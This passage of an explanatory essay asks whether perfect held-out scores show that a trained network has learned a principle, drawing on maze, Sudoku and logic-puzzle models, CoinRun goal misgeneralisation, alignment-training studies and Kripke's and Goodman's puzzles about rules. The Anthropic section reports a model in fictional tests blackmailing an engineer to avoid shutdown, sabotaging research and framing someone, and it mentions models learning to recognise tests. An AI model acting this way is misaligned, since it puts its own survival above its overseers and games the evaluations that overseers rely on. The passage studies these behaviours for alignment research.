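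Ren and Liu eliminated the failures on simple puzzles by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. Accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%, and it reached 96.9% when they also took a majority vote over several versions of each puzzle and several saved copies of the network.

The versions used in the vote differed only in their labels. Swapping the 3s and 8s in a Sudoku leaves it exactly as difficult, and a policy that had learned the rules would do equally well on both versions. Yet voting over nine relabelled versions raised the original network's accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that another Sudoku network failed some puzzles but could solve 89% of them under at least one of eight relabellings. Both networks were sensitive to a change that does not affect a puzzle's difficulty.

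Researchers disagree about how the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves puzzles. Ren and Liu describe it as guessing, because its error on a single puzzle tends to stay level for many rounds and then drop suddenly to zero. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe it as gradually refining a solution that takes account of the puzzle's constraints. Part of their evidence is that accuracy improves steadily from round to round. But that accuracy is averaged over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found a smooth average even though individual puzzles improved in sudden jumps. Under either description, the model still fails on some easy puzzles.

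### Gradual decline with difficulty

Some researchers look at how accuracy changes as problems get harder. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles with up to seven objects and tested them on puzzles with eight to ten. In one puzzle, Block World, the policy must rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, one block at a time. One model, T5, solved 97% of new puzzles of the sizes used in training and 81% of the larger ones. Another, GPT-2, dropped from 25% to zero. Mannem and colleagues say T5's gradual decline is consistent with learning a rule rather than memorising.

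A smooth decline in accuracy as puzzles get longer is some evidence against a lookup table, which would fail at once on larger puzzles, but it doesn't show that a policy has learned the right rule. A policy that follows the right rule with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step completes $L$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, which declines smoothly as $L$ grows. A shortcut that picks the right step 95% of the time produces the same curve as a correct rule with a 5% error rate. Mannem and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which language models matched fragments of familiar problems, and the models' accuracy also fell as complexity increased.

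Accuracy can also collapse suddenly when a policy knows the rule. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves with $N$ discs. A policy that follows the correct rule but has a 5% chance of error on each move solves 86% of puzzles with two discs, 20% with five and about 0.1% with seven. How steeply accuracy falls therefore depends on how quickly solutions lengthen, as well as on what the policy has learned.

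The Block World results have a further problem, because the larger puzzles did not have longer solutions:

| Number of blocks | Average moves in the shortest solution | Puzzles solved by T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.05 | More than 93% |
| 8 | 9.15 | 84% |
| 9 | 8.61 | 84% |
| 10 | 8.37 | 75% |

The way the researchers generated the puzzles may explain this. They kept the first 100 of each size that their solver could complete within a search limit, which would favour short solutions. Applying the formula to these averages gives an error rate of at most 0.8% per move with seven blocks and about 3.4% with ten. These estimates are rough because only about 20 of the seven-block puzzles were held out for testing. But if T5 had followed one rule with a constant error rate, its accuracy should have stayed about the same or risen slightly. Instead, each move seems to have become less reliable as the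 number of blocks grew.

T5's mistakes are more informative than the slope. Only 4% of its failures on the larger puzzles were illegal moves. In most of the others, it returned to an earlier arrangement or stopped too soon. It had apparently learned which moves were allowed in a way that carried over to larger puzzles, but it did not always choose moves that led to the target.

The figure that always moves right stays at 100% accuracy in the longer corridors, even though it hasn't learned the rule. This is a problem for the view that a gradual decline suggests a policy has learned a rule, because accuracy that stays at 100% should suggest it even more strongly.

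### When a harder test is strong evidence

A harder test set is most useful when it gives a known shortcut more chances to fail. Suppose a shortcut picks the correct step 98% of the time, independently at each step, and one wrong step spoils the answer. It will solve 82% of ten-step problems but only 13% of hundred-step problems. A policy using it would have almost no chance of solving twenty hundred-step problems in a row, so doing so would be very strong evidence for the principle over the shortcut. Yang and colleagues' two arithmetic models are a practical example, since only longer calculations could tell them apart.

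A simple method can fail completely on some hard problems. Many ordinary Sudokus can be solved by repeatedly filling in any cell that has only one possible digit. According to *Speed is Confidence*, the puzzles its network could not solve under any relabelling had few such cells at the start and required trying out a digit and following the consequences. A policy that only fills in cells with one possible digit gets stuck on these puzzles, so a perfect score on a set of them would rule out that method.

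*OMEGA* has a similar example in counting. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done by listing cases. The harder problem is to count the $n$-letter words when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Since no finite list covers every $n$, the solver has to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives $3^n - 3$. A correct answer is good evidence that the policy can do more than list cases, provided the formula was not in its training data.

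In each of these examples, the tester can say which shortcut the extra difficulty defeats and why. Making mazes larger, by contrast, does not defeat dead-end filling.

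## Rules that pass the test without being the principle

DT-Net passed the size test with something close to dead-end filling, which worked because the larger mazes shared the properties of the training mazes that the method depends on. The same thing happens in other tasks, even when researchers keep the test problems strictly separate from the training problems. Networks have learned substitute rules for logical deduction, for what to pursue in a game, and for ethical conduct. Researchers found these rules by changing how they constructed the problems, usually without making them harder.

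### Logic problems made by two recipes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, asked whether BERT, a small language model then in wide use, could learn logical deduction from examples. They defined a class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts, some if-then rules and a query, and the model must answer true or false. A query counts as false if the facts and rules don't prove it. A small example:

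```
Facts:  kind, calm
Rules:  if kind and calm, then brave
        if brave, then happy
        if rich, then proud
Query:  happy?
```

The intended method is forward chaining, which adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already known and repeats until it reaches the query or nothing new follows. Here the first round adds "brave" and the second adds "happy", so the answer is true and the reasoning depth is two. The answer doesn't depend on what the adjectives mean. SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and depths from 0 to 6.

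BERT is large enough to carry out forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer read the problem and each later layer carried out one round of chaining. That version solved every problem up to depth 10. A trained BERT that fails on such problems therefore has enough capacity to solve them, but training isn't guaranteed to find the right weights.

The researchers generated training problems in two ways. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Rule-priority sampling chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to include, draws them at random, and works out the answer by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling first marks each adjective true or false at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks. Either method can produce any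 problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT on each recipe and tested each copy on new problems from both. The table shows percentage accuracy at each reasoning depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
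| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Forward chaining gives the right answer whichever recipe produced the problem. The model trained on rule-priority problems was nearly as accurate on problems of that kind, but it scored 57.3% on depth-6 problems from the other recipe, where guessing would score 50%. The model trained on the other recipe is more relevant to the argument from a perfect score, because at depth 1, where one round of reasoning is enough, it scored 100.0% on new problems from its own recipe but 66.9% on rule-priority problems.

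The size of that drop varies between training runs. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the experiment, and the model trained on label-priority problems still got 92.5% of rule-priority problems right at depth 1, but only 64.5% at depth 2.

### Counting the rules

BERT had learned to use what Zhang and colleagues call statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules: in the rule-priority set, 49.9% of queries were true in problems with 38 rules and 92.7% in problems with 80. The share rises because adding a rule can make more things provable but can never undo a proof. Almost any collection of such problems will have the same tendency unless someone designs it not to. The number of facts is another statistical feature, and so is the average number of conditions per rule, because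 a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

To check whether BERT relied on the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced version of the rule-priority set, in which half the queries were true at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on the ordinary set scored 95.5% on ordinary problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers say only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. Part of it probably has another cause, since a model trained on the balanced set also did slightly worse on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). But the first model's drop was nearly three times as large, so the conclusion that it relied on the number of rules still holds. Balanced training also raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the failure remained.

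Removing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. If a fraction $P$ of the queries with some property are true, then making half of them false without shrinking the set requires generating at least

$$k = \frac{0.5}{1-P}$$

times as many problems and discarding the surplus. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, $P$ is 0.908, so $k$ is more than 5. If the average number of conditions per rule must also lie in a narrow range, $P$ rises to 0.975 and $k$ to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well gives 0.991 and about 56. These figures are for one combination of values, and other combinations can be worse. Nor can anyone list all the features a network might use.

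A model trained on both recipes together scored between 95.6% and 99.9% on new problems from the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the label-priority recipe slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%. Each recipe creates its own correlations between the features and the answers. Mixing two recipes creates a third set, which a network can rely on only until the recipe changes. The researchers tried only one mixture, though, so a much more varied one might have worked better.

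Statistical features rarely determine an answer with certainty, and BERT's scores fell below 100% as the problems got deeper. At 95.5% accuracy, BERT would have about a 1% chance of getting 100 depth-6 problems right in a row, so a perfect score on such a test would have been good evidence against this particular shortcut. At depth 2, where its accuracy was 99.7%, the chance is 74%, so a perfect score would have been weak evidence.

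### Training on the steps of a proof

The number of rules helps predict whether a query is true, but it helps little in choosing the next rule to apply. Enström and colleagues therefore trained BART, a model of similar size, on proofs as well as answers.

Writing out a whole proof before answering did not help much. After training on rule-priority problems, the model that wrote proofs solved 75.2% of label-priority problems, while BERT solved 84.7% without writing proofs. The proof-writing model also did worse than BERT on rule-priority problems, the kind it was trained on.

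Another version worked one step at a time. The model output a rule, and an ordinary program applied it, updated the list of known facts and passed the new problem back. If the rule did not apply, the program rejected it and queried the model again. Enström and colleagues trained this version on each of three recipes (the third was the balanced set) and tested it on all three. Total accuracy was above 99.8% in every case. The version trained on rule-priority problems solved all the label-priority problems at depth 6 in the test set, where their copy of BERT had scored 50.0%.

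The shortcut was therefore avoidable. But the program kept track of what had already been proved, so the network did only part of the reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence that a network would find the whole method by itself. Most of the few remaining errors came from rules that the model had copied slightly wrong. In one case it wrote "courageous" instead of "fearless", which would be reasonable in ordinary English but was a mistake here because the words in the problem are only labels.

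Unfamiliar labels can cause a much bigger failure. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on rule-priority problems with the forward chaining written out. The models did well on new problems with familiar variable names. When the researchers substituted names absent from training, the standard model failed, often because it left out the new name or replaced it with a familiar one.

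Part of the cause lies in how a language model represents names. It stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Lazić and colleagues proved that for two names $i$ and $j$ absent from the training data, one step of gradient descent (the basic training procedure) changes the distance between their vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ as follows:

$$\lVert W_j^{(t+1)} - W_i^{(t+1)} \rVert \le \left(1 - \lambda\eta_t + \eta_t r^2 p_t\right)\lVert W_j^{(t)} - W_i^{(t)} \rVert.$$

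Here $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step, $\lambda$ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights, $r$ is the upper limit on the size of the network's internal features, and $p_t$ is the highest probability the model gives either name on any training example. As the model learns that these names never come up, $p_t$ approaches zero. Once $r^2 p_t$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the bracket is below 1 and the two vectors move closer at every step. Eventually the model can hardly tell new names apart. The researchers saw the same collapse with the more complicated training procedure that developers normally use.

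Combining three changes made results on new names reliable: many more names in training, a direct route for copying names from the problem to the answer, and vectors that were frozen or regularly reset. This suggests that the models had learned a usable method of deduction but could not apply it to symbols they could not tell apart. A test that reused the training vocabulary would not have revealed this fault, however deep the test problems were.

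Some networks do pass a longer test by using the intended method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes one that learned to follow chains of links from problems that needed at most four steps. It solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11 steps, by moving along the chain one link at a time. A shortcut that happened to work on longer chains could have produced the same perfect score, but the experiment also checked which method the network used.

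### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right of every level, the better policies solved almost all new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (systems that act by following a policy) on such levels, then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

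The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. It distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But the coin was always in the same place in the training levels, so the agent never had to distinguish the coin from its location.

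Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which separates this failure from ordinary incompetence. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. They compare two probabilities, which can be written as

$$P_{\text{goal}} = \sum_R w_R\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_d v_d\,P(\tau \mid d).$$

The first, $P_{\text{goal}}$, is the probability of the trajectory if some goal $R$ guides the policy, averaged over possible goals with weights $w_R$. The second, $P_{\text{fixed}}$, is its probability under a fixed way of responding, $d$, without a goal, averaged with weights $v_d$. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low but $P_{\text{goal}}$ is on average higher than $P_{\text{fixed}}$. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably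 headed for the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on observing behaviour.

So the agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, which fits moving right. The training method also uses a second output, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, one guiding the agent's actions and the other its predictions.

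The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they had ignored it completely.

Other games produced similar results. Agents that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to gather keys. When there were more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half.

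More training levels of the same kind would not have helped. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and another goal that correlates with the intended one throughout training. This failure therefore requires the same variety that prevents memorisation in CoinRun. An agent that had only memorised its levels could not have run capably past the coin in a new one.

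### How many separating levels training needs

Varying the coin's position did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test, and raising the percentage helped further.

The 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of separating levels in three grid-world games from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, a mouse that had to find cheese kept preferring the usual corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

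A small share of separating levels, where a substitute goal gives the wrong behaviour, can fail to train that goal out. Suppose these levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and the maximum reward in each level is 1. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops improving a policy once it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it may leave this policy unchanged whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the policy could have an average reward of at least 0.99 while ignoring the intended goal. A held-out test of 100 levels from the same generator could easily contain no separating level.

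Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels with the highest regret, meaning those where a policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so training returns to those levels more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method learned the right goal with only 1% separating levels. A version that only selects from existing levels can't choose a separating level if there are none, but one that could edit levels succeeded even then, provided its edits could move the cheese. The method also needs a correct reward in those unusual levels, which the researchers had by construction.

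If no levels separate the intended goal from the substitute, the reward does not favour the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The goal the agent learns then depends on other things, such as the network's design, the order of its training or chance.

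### Agents that differ only by random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The natural description is that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found that this description was misleading. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when choosing between the yellow gem and a green line, many strongly preferred the line while others strongly preferred the gem. Most agents were still competent,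 and a trained agent typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

The explanation lies in how the agents receive images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. If it uses the green grid, it will also find a green line, and an observer may think it has learned to recognise lines. If it uses the red grid, it will go for the yellow gem instead, and the observer may think it has learned to recognise yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on plain black backgrounds, where the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. An agent's choice there accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation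 unexplained.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found some whose behaviour was unique. For example, only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tested a different agent from the same training would not have discovered this preference. So when several runs of one method all get perfect scores, they may still have learned different rules, and even if one agent handles a separating input correctly, the next may not.

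Chance is only part of the explanation, however. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one goal object followed by another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together. For each agent, they scored every object and used the difference between two objects' scores to calculate the probability that the agent would choose one over the other, as the Rasch model does with ability and difficulty.

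Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, although nothing in training encouraged this. Shape influenced their choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent could reliably reach its latest goal and still prefer features of an earlier one, but this would show only when both were present.

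### Training a language model to behave well

No procedure like forward chaining can generate an answer key for ethical conduct, so developers test it by putting a language model in difficult situations and judging what it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to correct a fault that such a test had exposed. In fictional scenarios, a model had a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such evaluations.

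The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant declined the unethical option. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, collected the new responses, and removed the instructions before training. These responses explained the ethical reasons for the decision, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1%.

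This was close to a perfect score on the original evaluation. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios resembling the evaluation did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits. A model could do well on the evaluation by learning to behave ethically in general, or by learning only what to do in scenarios where an AI finds a tempting way to protect its goal. The training scenarios and the evaluation did little to distinguish the two.

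In a different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the assistant had no opportunity for blackmail or sabotage. Three million tokens of this data improved the evaluation result as much as 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment.

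The experiment doesn't establish that dissimilar data teaches the principle and similar data teaches a shortcut, because it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. For the advice dataset, Claude had rewritten every response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, little better than the original 22%, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the answers. A cleaner comparison would apply the same rewriting to both kinds of scenario. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, since the advice dataset was much smaller, and the researchers got similar results when they cut a selection of their datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

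Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion as the experiment. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the two models differ in many other ways.

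Even a superficial change to the input can reveal the difference between a rule and the principle. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the ethics of the situation were the same. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly reverted to the behaviour it associated with AI characters in its pretraining text.

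### When stories about good behaviour did not carry over

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, yet Anthropic reported that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The training seems to have generalized well beyond its examples, but a comparable experiment at another company had a much weaker result.

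OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining comes between the first training on general text and the later training for particular abilities. The researchers midtrained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose the aligned action. They midtrained a second copy on the same number in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

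On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The difference was smaller on questions from a safety textbook. In realistic conversations, the two copies with extra documents were about equally aligned, and both were at least as aligned as the third. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the copy that had read about well-behaved ones. In longer tasks where the copies acted on their own, their average scores did not differ significantly.

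The aligned documents changed how the model answered questions that resembled them, but there was little sign that they affected what it did elsewhere. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents had worked.

The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so giving reasons is not always enough. This bears on Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. However, neither study directly tests the other. Anthropic's documents covered a detailed account of one model's intended character, and it got its best results by combining them with carefully written conversations. OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. Its researchers say that other kinds of documents, or more documents, might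 work better. They also say that such training might make a model better at recognising tests, which would improve its scores without improving its conduct elsewhere.

### Why the held-out tests gave no warning

In all these cases the training and test sets favoured the same substitute, but the agreement arose in different ways.

In CoinRun the agreement was exact, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training and test level. In SimpleLogic it was only probabilistic. The number of rules predicted the answer in the training and test sets because the same procedure generated both, but it did not determine the answer, so a large enough test at the greater depths would have included mistakes.

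The agreement in Anthropic's case came from how the developers responded to the test. The blackmail scenarios had exposed a real fault in Claude Sonnet 4, which had not trained on anything like them. Once the researchers trained on similar scenarios, a low rate of misbehaviour there was no longer evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They therefore prefer to improve a model with data unlike the evaluation, so that the evaluation can still expose a rule that works only on the training scenarios.

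## What it means to have learned a general principle

We need to know what learning the principle would have involved before we can say that DT-Net, BERT or the CoinRun agents failed to learn it. People use "learned a principle" in two senses. In the output sense, a policy has learned a principle if it gives the right answer on every problem in a stated domain. In the method sense, it has learned the principle if it gets its answers by carrying out the rule.

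### Right answers and the right method

A policy can satisfy either sense without the other. Adding the numbers 0 to 4 on a five-hour clock gives only 25 possible problems, so a policy could store all 25 answers and get every problem right without adding. A person who adds long numbers column by column and knows when to carry is following the rule of addition, but if she makes a mistake in 1% of columns, she will get about 18% of twenty-digit sums wrong.

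Neither sense means much without a specified domain. "Always move right" is a good principle for corridors with the exit at the right-hand end, and it becomes a shortcut only when the domain also includes corridors with the exit on the left.

To use the method sense, we must also decide which methods count. Breadth-first search and dead-end filling both find the path in any loop-free maze, and a person can add two numbers by carrying digits or by combining two heaps of objects and counting them. Someone who says that a policy "carries out the rule" may mean that it follows one particular procedure, or any procedure that works throughout the domain.

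### Why no finite test fixes the rule

Philosophers have long argued that a finite set of correct answers can't show which rule produced them. Applied to a test, the argument runs:

1. The test contains a finite number of problems.
2. The domain contains other problems as well.
3. For any of those other problems, some rule agrees with the principle on the whole test and disagrees with it there.
4. A policy that follows such a rule gets the same perfect score as one that follows the principle.
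5. So the score alone does not show which rule the policy follows.

Premise 2 is false for a tiny domain such as the five-hour clock, where a test can cover every input. For larger domains, the important premise is premise 3. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves it by counting. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and we have seen the answers to $m$ inputs, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit those answers. At any other input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the $k$ answers.

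In their example, the inputs and answers are the numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19. We see that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, but $19^{16}$ functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. One of them is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}.$$

The added product is zero at all three inputs we have seen, but at 0 it makes the rival function's output 9. If we test 0 and get 0, we can rule out that rival. Multiplying the product by $x$ gives a new rival that fits all four results but gives 0 instead of 1 at the next input. Each test divides the number of functions that fit the results by 19 but doesn't narrow the possible outputs at untested inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues add that if someone picks functions at random until one passes a held-out test, that function does no better than chance on all other inputs.

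The best-known version of the argument is about addition. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

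Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

Testing larger numbers cannot rule out every version of quus. A policy that correctly adds 999 and 999 does not follow quus as defined above, but it could follow a version with the threshold at 1,000, and there is always a version with a threshold beyond the largest number in the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts that Kripke redefines quus to differ from addition only for numbers too large for the person to add. Following that version would never lead her to a wrong answer, so it matters to a theory of meaning but not to someone who relies on her sums.

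It doesn't help either if she can explain what she is doing. Suppose she says that adding means counting two heaps together. The lecture notes *Skepticism About Meaning 2* quote Kripke's reply that she has also counted only finitely many heaps, so by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more items. A language model that describes carrying correctly could likewise fail to carry in longer sums.

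The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke's sceptic asks whether any fact about a person makes it true that she meant addition, rather than how anyone could find out, which is a tester's question. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models. The training data take the place of the person's past sums, and success on a set of out-of-distribution problems only makes the finite record longer.

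With quus, a tester at least knows to try large numbers, but Goodman's "grue" example offers no such help. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983; first published in 1955) calls an object grue if someone examines it before a certain time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give different predictions for the first emerald that someone examines after $t$. If $t$ falls after a policy's release, no test before release can distinguish a grue-like rule from the principle, however hard the problems are.

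### Simplicity as a reason to infer a rule

Most people find quus needlessly complicated. If simpler rules are more probable, and if training tends to find them, a perfect score is good evidence that the policy has learned addition. Solomonoff induction makes the preference for simpler rules precise. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a program for quus needs 20 more bits than one for addition, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. No computer can do the full calculation, but Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of it as an ideal and see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

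On this view, testing with larger numbers can be very informative, depending on how we divide probability among the rival rules. Suppose we give addition a probability of one half and divide the other half among quus-like rules with thresholds $N = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, where the rule with threshold $N$ gets a share of $1/(N(N+1))$. A correct answer to 999,999 + 999,999 rules out every threshold below a million. The remaining rules have only a millionth of the rivals' half, so the probability of addition rises to 99.9999%. But if we spread the rivals' half evenly over thresholds up to a trillion, the same answer leaves addition at almost exactly 50%.

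So the simplicity reply depends on an assumption that the test doesn't supply. Experience alone can't supply it either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their counting argument also applies when a learner uses past problems to learn which kinds of rule to expect, so every successful learner must start with some preference.

It is also hard to say what "simple" means. "Grue" looks complicated because its definition mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his reply, which introduces the word "bleen" for things that are examined before $t$ and are blue, or are not examined before $t$ and are green. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention a time. Goodman argued that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of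 Induction* (2020) suggests that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. A neural network has a different history, so the rules that are simple for it may not be simple in English.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to avoid this dependence on language by arguing that some properties are objectively more natural than others. He argued that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's objection that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

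Even if we agree on what is simple, preferring simple rules raises a more serious problem when we judge trained policies, because the shortcut is often simpler than the principle. "Always move right" is a shorter instruction than "find the exit and move towards it", and a policy can follow it without detecting the exit. A preference for simple rules makes quus and grue improbable but can make the most likely kind of shortcut more probable. It favours the principle only once the training data has ruled out the simpler rules by including inputs where they and the principle require different actions.

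A short rule may also be hard for training to find. Zhang and colleagues hand-built a version of BERT that does forward chaining, the intended method. It used only a small share of the network's weights, and every layer after the first had the same weights. Yet training produced a BERT that relied on features such as the number of rules in a problem.

### The same doubt about people

A student who passes an arithmetic exam has also answered only finitely many questions. Kripke's example was a person, so if his argument showed that no policy could have learned addition, it would show that no person could have either. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". Accepting the argument for machines while ignoring it for people would be unreasonable.

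This reply shows that the argument isn't a special objection to machines, but it doesn't entitle us to the same confidence in both. When a student passes an exam, we also know a good deal about how people learn arithmetic and what mistakes they make. We don't see students who add correctly up to 56 and then always answer 5. We know much less about which rules a given training method tends to produce, and researchers have found networks with rules that would be bizarre in a person. The general doubt applies equally to every policy, so a reason to trust one less than another has to be more specific. For example, a tester can check whether every exit in the training corridors was on the right.

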